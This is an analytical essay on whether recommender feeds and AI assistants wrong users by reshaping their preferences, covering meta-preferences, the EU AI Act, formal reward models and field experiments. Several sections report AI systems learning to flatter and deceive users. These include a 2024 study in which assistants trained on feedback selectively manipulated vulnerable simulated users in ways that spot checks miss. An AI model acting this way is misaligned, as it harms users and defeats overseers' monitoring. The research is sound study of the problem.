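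The company's conduct seems the right place to look for a wrong. A company that didn't know its ranking was changing people's tastes acted differently from one that saw the change in its data and carried on because viewing went up. Someone at the second company decided to continue, so it hardly matters whether we say the software manipulated anyone. Intention isn't what makes a change of preferences objectionable, since the English teacher intended to change her pupil's tastes and the feed perhaps intended nothing.

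### What the user would have agreed to

Consent might be one difference between a welcome change in preferences and a manipulative one. Ashton and Franklin think we have to know the user's meta-preferences to tell the two apart. Meta-preferences can conflict with preferences, as in a guilty pleasure, when someone enjoys a film but wishes he didn't. People also have meta-preferences about the future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that prevented every change in its users' tastes would keep him as he is, against his wishes. He might also care how he acquires the taste, and be glad to get it by cooking with a friend but object if a supermarket produced it in him without his knowledge.

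They suggest that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change someone could ask her first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show her the tastes it has inferred. If it has inferred from her viewing that she loves musicals from the 1970s, she can say whether she really does or just happened to watch some.

This standard has an advantage over any standard that depends on ratings. The woman wanted to stay a reader, and nobody asked her. She could have made that complaint on the day she installed the feed, and it doesn't depend on whether reading is better than scrolling or on how her two sets of ratings compare. The standard also explains why the mushroom-hater would have no complaint about a recipe app that changed his tastes just as much.

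Asking users for permission to change their preferences would be awkward in practice. One clip changes almost nothing, so asking before each one would be pointless, and asking about the next thousand would require a forecast that nobody can yet make with much confidence. Franklin and colleagues add that meta-preferences shouldn't always take priority. A weak wish to be the sort of person who likes opera is not a good reason to override a strong love of pop.

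More seriously, a system can shape meta-preferences too. Suppose the feed first shows the woman months of clips mocking people who are proud of reading, until she no longer minds losing the habit. It then asks whether it may change her tastes, and she says yes. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could get round their standard this way, and say nobody knows how easy that would be. They think meta-preferences are at least more stable than ordinary preferences. A burger bar, for example, may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy.

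Objecting that she never agreed to the change in her meta-preferences appeals to a third level of preference, which a system could also influence, as it could any level above that. Most people have no settled views at the third level. Asking what she would want under ideal conditions doesn't clearly help, because someone has to decide which conditions are ideal. Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual choice of full information, calm and plenty of time itself expresses a meta-preference. Some people, for example, feel most themselves when they are emotional.

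Another way to stop the regress is to go by the meta-preferences the user had before the system could influence them. This works tolerably well for someone who first installs a feed at 40, but badly for someone who has had one since she was ten. It would also hold people who started later to views they may since have had good reason to give up.

Requiring permission in advance would also rule out some changes that people are right to welcome. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after noticing that Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify had offered her a "sapphic" playlist. It is hard to imagine her giving permission for this beforehand. On Brown's account, people are authentic to the extent that they act on desires they endorse on reflection, and to the extent that they understand what those desires are. Recommenders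 can affect both, and House's recommendations helped her understand her desires.

Recommenders often hinder the first because they learn mostly from behaviour, as Tom's feed did. Someone who pauses on a video for twelve seconds may have hated it or looked up because her husband was talking, but a system that learns from the pause will tend to show her more videos like it.

It can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills up with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and responds by seeing less of her family. The feed may instead have picked the posts because of where in London she lives. House and Farah both drew conclusions about themselves from a pattern they couldn't explain, and neither had agreed to anything. But House could check her conclusion against her own feelings,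 and they supported it. Colburn's test for covert influence applies here too. If the woman would keep her new tastes after seeing how the feed had produced them, her case looks more like House's, though the feed may have influenced the standards by which she judges them.

### Legitimate change and the role of an assistant

The researcher Nora Ammann asks what separates legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) takes up this question and explains why appealing to better information is an incomplete answer. If people's preferences changed only because they learned more, an AI system could aim at whatever they would want if they were well informed. But values also change through drift, through deliberate choice, as when someone practises an art in order to appreciate it, and through experiences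 that transform a person. In these cases, the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones. Serving whatever the person wants at the moment risks rewarding the system for changing her, and weighing her past and future selves brings back the problem of choosing the weights.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. They think a system should follow the norms that suit its role, and for a general-purpose assistant the relevant norm is the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what a user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets the user's values grow and change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them, and it respects other people's values too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected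 to negotiate the details.

Human professions already work partly like this. In many legal systems, a lawyer may not make a secret profit from a client's affairs, even if the client benefited and wouldn't have minded. The rule doesn't depend on proof of a loss or on the client's preferences, including preferences about their own preferences, so nobody can get round it by changing them. This is a considerable advantage over a standard based on meta-preferences. If Ruth, who came to prefer her assistant to her friends, asked it whether to bother arranging a dinner, a role norm could forbid it from discouraging her just to keep her talking to it, even if she would have been content at home.

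The proposal doesn't fully answer Ammann's question, because we can apply a norm against manipulating people's values only if we can tell which influences are manipulative. But it makes the question easier, because we don't need a general theory of how values may change in order to agree that an assistant shouldn't flatter its users to keep them talking.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers already train assistants on norms more than on preferences. Developers typically ask raters whether a model's answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, not which answer they would personally enjoy. ChatGPT's flattering update suggests that training that relies more on what users like can lead a model to flatter them.

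A feed's role is much less obvious. If a feed is like a librarian, it should help the woman find what she is looking for and not try to wean her off novels. If it is like a shop window, it is supposed to tempt her, and she has little to complain about unless it deceives her. Platforms have encouraged both comparisons. The librarian seems closer for a service that claims to know what each user wants, but the choice depends on what we want feeds to be, and we can't decide that from users' preferences alone.

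### Why it matters whether we call it harm

It has mattered little so far whether the woman complains that the feed harmed her or that it wronged her in some other way, but it matters a great deal in European law. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if further conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

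The corresponding clause in the 2021 draft, which Franklin and colleagues quote, covered subliminal techniques that caused physical or psychological harm. The final version covers more techniques and doesn't limit the kind of harm in the same way, but it still requires harm.

The ban probably doesn't cover the satisfied woman's case, for more than one reason. The platform would argue that its techniques were not purposefully manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the law was final, proposed identifying such techniques by their incentives, intent and covertness, partly to exclude systems that manipulate only incidentally. By that standard, the feed that only predicts her next video would not be covered, but the one that plans a year ahead might be. Because the Act refers to a technique's effect, the company need not have aimed to distort anyone's behaviour, but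 the technique must still be "purposefully" manipulative.

The condition about informed decisions is a bigger obstacle. When the woman opens the app this evening, she knows what it offers and she wants it. The feed changed what she wants, but not her ability to decide. A lawyer could reasonably argue that her decisions were uninformed during the months when her tastes were changing, because she didn't know the videos were changing them. But the Act's wording fits a system that tricks someone into a purchase much better than one that gradually alters someone's tastes.

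The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention harm in the form of important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and say that it may build up over time. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 refer to physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. A user who contentedly moves from novels to clips suffers none of these. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests that the cumulative harm from a recommender could include years lost to mindless scrolling. But a court would have to decide whether years she enjoyed count as lost, the puzzle we started with, before it could apply the law to her.

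Susser and colleagues could reply that manipulation is itself a harm because it damages the process of deciding. But if the Act used "harm" in that sense, the harm condition would add almost nothing, since any technique that met the other conditions would automatically meet it. A court would more likely look for some further damage, and the requirement that the damage be significant supports this reading.

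The woman could still benefit indirectly from the ban, because it also covers harm to other people and groups. If the same manipulative technique left many users sleepless or in debt, a regulator could act against it without deciding whether she was one of its victims. Protecting her directly would require a different kind of rule, such as a ban on certain techniques regardless of their results, or a numerical limit on how far a system may shift what its users want.

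## Formal models and simulations of systems that change preferences

To limit how far a system may shift its users' preferences, we need a way to describe changing preferences and a baseline to measure the shift from. Most AI training has neither. Developers usually train a system to maximize its total score under a reward function, a rule that scores each of the system's actions, and they assume that the user's own way of scoring stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption.

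In their model, a user is always in one of several "cognitive states", each with its own reward function. Each action the system takes can move the user to another state. A user in one state can also score actions that the system takes while he is in a different state. For example, a user who still reads can score a life of scrolling, as the woman with the feed did before she installed it.

A cognitive state includes anything that affects those scores, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. Someone who values a feed more because she has learned that it carries Portuguese lessons has changed state, and so has someone whose tastes have shifted. Carroll and colleagues accept this broad definition because the methods developers use to learn what people want can't reliably separate changes in belief from changes in taste. "Influence" in their results therefore need not be a change of preference.

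### Influence and ambiguity

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the model, the baseline is a policy that always does nothing. The user's state would still change under this baseline, with certain probabilities, and a policy influences the user if it alters those probabilities. A training objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the user.

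An objective can create an influence incentive that no one intended. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting as unpredictably as possible, and unpredictable recommendations happen to change users' tastes. Every optimal policy then changes those tastes, so the objective creates an influence incentive even though users' tastes don't affect the score.

A feed has to show something, so it isn't obvious what would count as doing nothing. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranks posts by votes would probably show it. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The causal account of harm requires the same choice of default.

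A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards the user would have in every state they could reach. If one policy is best by all of those standards, it doesn't matter which version of the user we listen to, but in an ambiguous situation someone has to choose between versions.

### When it pays to change Bob

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him some, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, in which case he keeps or recovers his original outlook. Each showing scores −100 by his original standards, even after he has become a believer, and +100 by a believer's standards. Doing nothing scores +10 by his original standards and −100 by a believer's. The scores for doing nothing are borrowed from another example in the paper, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically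 identical.

By Bob's original standards, the system should never show him conspiracy theories, but by a believer's standards it always should, so the case is normatively ambiguous. Now suppose the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each moment, using the standards he holds at the time.

| Number of steps | Showing conspiracy theories every time | Doing nothing every time | Higher total |
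|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 | Doing nothing |
| 3 | −100 + 200 = 100 | 30 | Changing Bob |
| 10 | −100 + 900 = 800 | 100 | Changing Bob |

The system loses 100 points on the first showing, regains them on the second, and is ahead from the third onward. Over ten showings it earns 800 points by changing Bob's preferences, although the same showings score −1,000 by his original ones.

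Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. They think it is close to what recommender systems maximise when developers train them by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that aims for the highest total reward over many steps. These systems typically learn from clicks, and each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment.

Someone might object that the scores were chosen to produce this result. If Bob is horrified by what he would become, he should score the first showing far below −100, because it leads to all the others. At −1,000, converting him would earn −100 over ten steps, and the system would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues reply that if the original Bob may adjust his scores to get the result he wants, the converted Bob may raise his own in response, and so on without end. This seems right, and it also shows how much the result depends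 on treating a point from one Bob as worth the same as a point from the other, which was also a difficulty for Pettigrew's weighted averages.

We can apply the same sum to the woman who gave up novels, counting each month as one step. If she stays a reader, every month scores 8. If the feed converts her, the first month scores 3 and every later month scores 8, so a system that maximised her ratings would lose 5 points by changing her and never recover them. If she came to rate scrolling 9 instead, the system would gain a point a month after the first and be ahead from the seventh month. In the long run, such a system gains by changing people when their later ratings will show them to be more satisfied. The usual test of harm shows a benefit in the same cases because it makes nearly the same comparison as the training objective, so it can't serve as an independent check on the system.

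In the example with identical numbers, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she is energised and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she will be too tired to welcome it. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the scores can recommend both, the same difficulty as with the feed and the English teacher. One could object that the model leaves out something relevant, such as whether Diana chose to install the trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but they doubt that designers could put everything relevant into the scores.

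### The reluctant poet

An obvious remedy is to score the system by the user's initial preferences. If later preferences don't affect the score, it seems the system can't benefit from changing them.

Carroll and colleagues show that a system can harm users whose preferences it shaped, using an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Becoming a poet would change his preferences, so that he would hate that life and score each further step of it −10. By his original preferences, the best policy is still to push him into poetry and keep pushing for as long as the assistant runs.

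Someone who thinks that people's deepest ambitions count even after they lapse might accept a few bad years for Derek. But this objective gives no weight to his later misery, and Carroll and colleagues point out that one can construct cases in which that misery is arbitrarily great.

Holding the original preferences fixed can also keep people stuck with them. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the developers recorded his preferences, the best policy would be to keep him believing, and to convert him again if he ever lost interest. Asking him again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because the system would already have made sure he gave the same answer. A therapy chatbot trained this way might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that a user endorsed in his first session.

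Letting the last version of the user judge everything is no better, because the system can gain by choosing what that version will want. For Derek, the best policy under this rule is to push him into poetry until the final step and then stop. His old ambition then returns, and he approves of a life he hated while he was living it.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. Each specifies whose scores the system should maximise.

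| Objective | Whose scores count | What it recommends for Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Convert him, given three steps or more | Makes users easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The last self's, for the whole course | Convert him, even in one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The first self's, for the whole course | Keep him as he started | Traps users, or makes them miserable as it does Derek |
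| Natural shifts reward | Those of the selves he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Pushes Derek into poetry; can't aim at better preferences than he would have had anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, if his preferences develop as they would have anyway | Leave him alone | Forbids welcome changes too |
| Myopic reward | The current self's, for the next step only | Leave him alone, but keep him believing if he already does | Favours clickbait; makes systems less capable |
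| Privileged reward | One self that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | The designer may choose badly, or the system may change that self in serving it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every reachable self's, compared with doing nothing | Leave him alone | May permit nothing at all |

Real-time reward corresponds to Bykvist's rule, which judges each period of a life by the preferences the person has during that period. The natural shifts objective uses the preferences a person would have developed on his own. It fails in Derek's case because, left alone, he would go on wanting to be a poet. The constrained version avoids this failure by ruling out any policy that changes how his preferences develop. But it would also stop an assistant from helping a man to enjoy travelling if he would otherwise have gone on dreading it.

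The comparison matters for assistants as well as feeds. Developers commonly train an assistant on people's judgements of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them, so flattering a rater or hiding a mistake can win a higher score. When developers train the assistant on one answer at a time, the method also resembles myopic reward. Both resemblances depend on simplifying assumptions, but they are consistent with ChatGPT's flattery of users after OpenAI trained it partly on their ratings.

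### What every self would accept

Unambiguous desirability is the most cautious of the eight. A policy passes only if every version of the user that the system could bring about scores it at least as high as doing nothing. A policy that influences the user can still pass this test. The designer then picks a passing policy for which no other passing policy scores higher with some versions and lower with none.

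A feed that reminded the woman to stop at bedtime might pass, since she wants enough sleep whether she prefers reading or scrolling. But Bob, before his preferences changed, would reject the conspiracy theories, Diana, when tired, would reject every nudge, and the teenager who likes scrolling would reject her English teacher's influence, so in cases like these the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

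The rule also favours inaction. Doing nothing always passes, because it can't be worse than itself. If Bob starts as a believer, the rule permits doing nothing even though this returns him to his original outlook against his present wishes. Any other action can be vetoed by any reachable self, including one that only brutal manipulation would produce. A system with more power over people can reach more selves, so the rule permits it to do less. That may be a sensible restriction on powerful systems, but it also lets a very strange self block a harmless improvement.

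Unambiguous desirability can also permit doubtful influence. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, which scores −1 by his standards. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. This scores 0 by his original standards but −5 by his new, anxious ones. In the paper's list of best policies, unambiguous desirability recommends frightening him. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank more, and each judges by its own fixed level of worry, so none of them counts the extra worry against the policy. Carroll and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess, but it seems to be a real gap, because a rule based on how each self judges the outcome can miss what is bad about becoming a different self.

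### Why shorter planning is no cure

Converting Bob didn't raise the system's score over two steps, which suggests that developers could avoid the problem by limiting how far ahead a system plans. The paper's first theorem explains the appeal of this idea. It applies when a user has two possible reward functions, switches from the first to the second only if the system takes a certain action, and can't switch back. Suppose the system could earn a higher long-run average score per step after the switch than it could by leaving the user as he was. Then, if it plans far enough ahead, every policy that is best by real-time reward changes the user.

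The system takes a loss only once, when it makes the change, but the gain recurs, so even a tiny gain eventually outweighs the loss. If the woman came to rate scrolling 8.1 instead of 9, changing her would still produce a net gain from the 52nd month.

A shorter horizon helps prevent influence that lowers reward at first and raises it later. A system can't learn a strategy that takes longer than the period it plans for, and it may not have time to make up the early loss. But some influence raises reward immediately and lowers it later. A clickbait headline gets a click today and makes the user trust the site less tomorrow. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait because the lost trust falls outside its horizon. A system that plans two steps ahead does best by showing real news first and clickbait second, when losing trust can no longer reduce the reward it plans for. According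 to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A designer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore make it worthwhile for the system to change people's tastes, and there is no general reason to expect that any length avoids both problems.

### Recommenders trained on simulated users

These arguments concern the best policies, which a real learning algorithm might never find. Simulations can test whether an algorithm finds them, but not how people respond, because researchers write the rules by which simulated users change. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) makes the general point that simulations let researchers explore what would happen under different systems, but depend on assumptions that may not hold outside the simulation. The main simulations of preference change date from 2021 to 2024.

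Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns reward when the user clicks. Their "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Drawing on studies of social media, they assumed that each article from the opposing side makes the user more partisan, which raises his chance of clicking on his own side's articles, up to 75%.

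This could get the recommender more clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks from the strong left user. If ten right-wing articles were enough to push him to the ceiling, the recommender would get about 1 click from those ten and 15 from the next twenty, for a total of about 16.

The researchers trained the recommender on five kinds of user, then ran it 10,000 times with each. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they already liked, because nothing it showed them would change them. It used the same strategy with users it had not been trained on.

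A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards by choosing at random for the first third and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because their algorithm kept settling on the polarising strategy when a mostly harmless one was available. The similar rewards also suggest that, at least in this setting, a company would lose little by forbidding the harmful strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the words "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, but only the probability of a click changes in the simulation.

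Formal models offer a precise test of whether a recommender exploits its effect on people. Researchers train the same algorithm twice, once in a world where recommendations change users and once in a world where they don't, and check whether its choices ever differ. This is a good way to distinguish a feed that shows someone clips because he likes them from one that shows them to make him like them. Researchers can run the test only in simulation, because nobody can switch off the effect of recommendations on real people.

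Preferences can also shift when a system does no planning. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, describe a model they developed at Facebook. The probability that the system recommends an item depends on how well the item matches the user's apparent tastes. The user then comes to like matching items slightly more and other items slightly less. They prove that even if this drift is mild, the user's preferences never settle unless someone intervenes. In their simulations, the chance that the user likes an item rises towards certainty if he was initially inclined to like it and falls towards zero if he wasn't. The effect is stronger when the recommendations are less random.

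This result follows largely from the assumption that people drift towards what they already like, and other assumptions give different results. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) identifies conditions under which users' interests do settle, and Mollabagher (2025) modelled "reactive" users who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their original preferences. Many people probably do something like this when they notice a feed has become repetitive, but nobody can tell how many from a model.

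Bhagat and colleagues also ran a test on a large video platform, ranking videos with borderline nudity lower for users who kept seeing a lot of them. Those users saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2%, so showing them the most had not produced the most engagement. The result doesn't show that the platform had changed anyone's tastes, since people who never much liked the videos might also use a service more when it showed them fewer.

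### Estimating and penalising a shift

Carroll and colleagues (2022) tried to predict how a recommender would change its users before anyone deployed it. Each simulated user's taste was a direction on a circle, and an item scored higher the closer it lay to that direction. Users gradually moved towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers trained a model on 7,500 ten-step records of which items users saw and which they chose. The model could then estimate how tastes would develop under a recommender that the users had never used.

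They also defined shifts as "safe" by two standards, the user's initial taste and the taste the user would have developed under random recommendations, which they used to approximate having no recommender. They trained some recommenders only to maximise engagement, and others to give equal weight to engagement and to how well items would have suited the user by each of the two standards, so that each of the three scores counted equally.

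| Recommender | Score by the user's current taste (engagement) | By his initial taste | By his taste under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans further ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans further ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned further ahead got the most engagement, by giving users things they would earlier have found worthless. The penalty largely corrected this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes that loss as slight, though it is about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily. The improvement in the other two columns is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was trained on those scores.

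In practice, a company couldn't observe its users' tastes directly and would have to rely on the learned model. When the researchers relied on it, the model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised recommender's total over the three scores at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. An auditor using such a model might correctly identify the worse of two feeds but greatly underestimate how bad it was.

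Two features of the simulation limit how far its results apply to real platforms. First, the researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable so that recommenders would do better by moving users toward those tastes, and they acknowledge that not every real setting will be like this. Second, random recommendations are a poor substitute for having no system, because they also shifted users' tastes, in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. Without a system, the woman who gave up novels would have spent her evening reading a book rather than watching a shuffled list of videos.

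### Assistants trained on simulated feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used actual language models instead of invented recommenders. They trained the models by reinforcement learning to earn good feedback from simulated users in conversations like those people have with assistants. According to *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, a shorter account of the same study, another language model played the user and rated each reply on a 10-point scale. When the assistant advised the user on what to do, a further model predicted whether the user would then do something harmful.

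The assistants reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users, and the share of harmful conversations rose sharply with training. Most importantly, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the assistants learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly towards everyone else.

This makes the behaviour hard to detect. If a company checked one conversation from each of 50 random users, there would be about a 36% chance that none was vulnerable and every conversation would look fine. Average satisfaction would be even less informative, since manipulated users give high ratings too. OpenAI's small trial of its flattering update, which users liked, had a similar weakness.

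The study is better evidence about assistants than about people. The assistants' replies came from real language models, so the study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation without anyone asking for it. But the researchers decided how vulnerable the users were, and a language model predicted how they would behave. Today's assistants are much more capable than those of 2024, which probably makes them better at recognising a vulnerable user, but whether they exploit one depends on how their developers train them.

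### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose allowing a system a limited amount of influence on its user's preferences, as a compromise between forbidding all influence and permitting any that increases the system's reward. They criticise unambiguous desirability because following it would often mean doing nothing. Instead, they suggest comparing the user's expected preferences at each step with those she would have under a baseline policy. The system must keep the sum of these differences within a fixed limit and each difference below a cap.

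We can score the woman's preference as her rating for scrolling minus her rating for reading. She starts at −5, and in the baseline she stays there. If the feed moves her to +5 by one point a month, her monthly gaps from the baseline rise from 1 to 10 and total 55 over ten months. If it moves her all the way in the first month, each gap is 10 and the total is 100. Over those ten months, a budget of 60 would allow the gradual change but not the sudden one. If she stays at +5, each further month adds 10, so the gradual change exceeds the budget in the eleventh month. Any lasting shift eventually exceeds a fixed budget, so whoever sets the budget also has to decide how many months to count.

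Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far preferences can be from the baseline at any moment. With a cap of 4, a feed could shift the woman by 4 points overnight but never by 5, even over ten years. To limit speed, the rule would have to compare each month's gap with the previous month's. The formula also uses average preferences, so a system that was equally likely to make someone much more religious or much less so could count as having no influence. The 2024 model by Carroll and colleagues avoids this because it compares the probabilities of every possible course.

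These faults look fixable, but choosing a baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran say that minimal intervention may suit some settings, while an educational system might do better with a human tutor as its baseline. The English teacher's kind of influence uses none of the budget when measured against a tutor, but could use all of it when measured against no intervention. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for someone whose preferences were already harming him, as in addiction. Someone still has to judge which changes are good, but the budget expresses that judgement in a few numbers that regulators and users can see and dispute.

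Kanwal and Tran report no experiment. The rule depends on how far someone's preferences differ from what they would otherwise have been, which none of these studies measured in real people. Nobody can observe the same woman with and without the feed, but researchers can randomly assign similar people to different systems and compare the groups.

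## Experiments that assign people to a feed or an assistant

If researchers assign people to systems at random, the groups should be alike in other respects, so a later difference between them is evidence of what the system did. In 2023, the social network X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between two feeds, which made such an experiment easy to run. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered these posts, hid some and added others. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks, without the company's help. At the end, 4,965 of them answered questions about politics.

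About three quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the rest the chronological one. The experiment therefore tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

| At the end of the study | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities (score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
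| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable (%) | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment (%) | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account (%) | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right on all four measures, by roughly 4 to 7 points. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views barely moved. The switch had no detectable effect on party loyalty, hostility between the parties or wellbeing.

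Among these measures, ranking policy areas by importance comes close to expressing a preference, a view of the Trump investigations is partly a belief, and following an account is behaviour. Even the ranking is ambiguous, since someone may move immigration up her list because she cares more about it than she did or because she has read that it is rising.

### Did switching back undo the effect?

Switching the algorithm off changed none of these outcomes. The experiment didn't directly test whether changes caused by the algorithm last after it is switched off, because nobody in it went from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and back. The people who switched the algorithm off were different from those who switched it on, and had been using it for an unknown time before the study began.

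There are still two reasons to think the effect lasts. First, after seven weeks, people who had newly switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along, as we would expect if it had changed the second group's answers earlier and the change had lasted. Second, there is a plausible mechanism. The algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the accounts they already had. Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed would be 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the study on the algorithm than for people who had never switched to it. Someone who returned to the chronological feed would therefore still see posts from some of the accounts the algorithm had led them to follow.

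The main alternative explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. People on the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have a degree. The difference between switching on and switching off remained after the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as how much someone likes to control what she reads. I wouldn't be confident without a trial that switched the same people on and then off.

 

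The result also changes how we should read an earlier null finding. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one and found no effect on their political attitudes. That study only tested switching the algorithm off, which also had no effect in the X experiment. It therefore can't rule out an effect from switching the algorithm on, though many people took it as evidence that feed algorithms don't affect politics.

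### Changing what the feed contains

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that re-ranked posts on X as people scrolled. A language model picked out political posts that expressed several kinds of hostility, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to any cooperation with the other party. The study had 1,256 participants and ran for ten days before the 2024 US election. *Science* published it in 2025. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others', while control groups kept their usual feeds.

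Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Compared with the control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years' worth of change in American partisan hostility. That comparison makes the effect sound larger than 2 points out of 100 does. In surveys inside the feed, participants also reported about 5 points less anger when they saw fewer hostile posts and 5 points more when they saw extra ones. These emotional effects had disappeared by the survey a day after the treatment ended. Because that survey came so soon, nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

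The outcome is a feeling about a group of people, which isn't quite a preference, though it could easily affect whom someone wants as a neighbour or a son-in-law. Two other findings matter more for the question of whether a system can harm users whose preferences it shaped. The re-ranking had no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted posts, so a company that watched only its engagement figures would probably have missed the change in its users. About three quarters of participants also said the extension hadn't affected their experience, so most didn't notice what the experiment was doing, even though they had agreed to take part in it.

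A large set of experiments on video recommendations found much less. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, people watched a video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. For some people, two of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others, three did. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos and made some sequences increasingly extreme. The experiments had 8,883 participants in all, and a typical session lasted about 23 minutes.

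The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos that liberals chose was 6 percentage points higher than with balanced recommendations, and the share that conservatives chose was 12 points lower. But this doesn't show that their tastes changed, because someone picking at random would also have moved about 12 points towards whichever side the site offered more of. Attitudes hardly changed. The first three experiments could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, both in the same experiment.

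Moderates who began with a liberal video ended up with different views from those who began with a conservative one, and this difference was two or three times the smallest effect the experiments could detect. So 23 minutes was long enough to change some people's views, but having one more slanted recommendation out of four made little difference. Liu and colleagues say that they can't rule out effects from months of exposure or effects on a small number of susceptible people.

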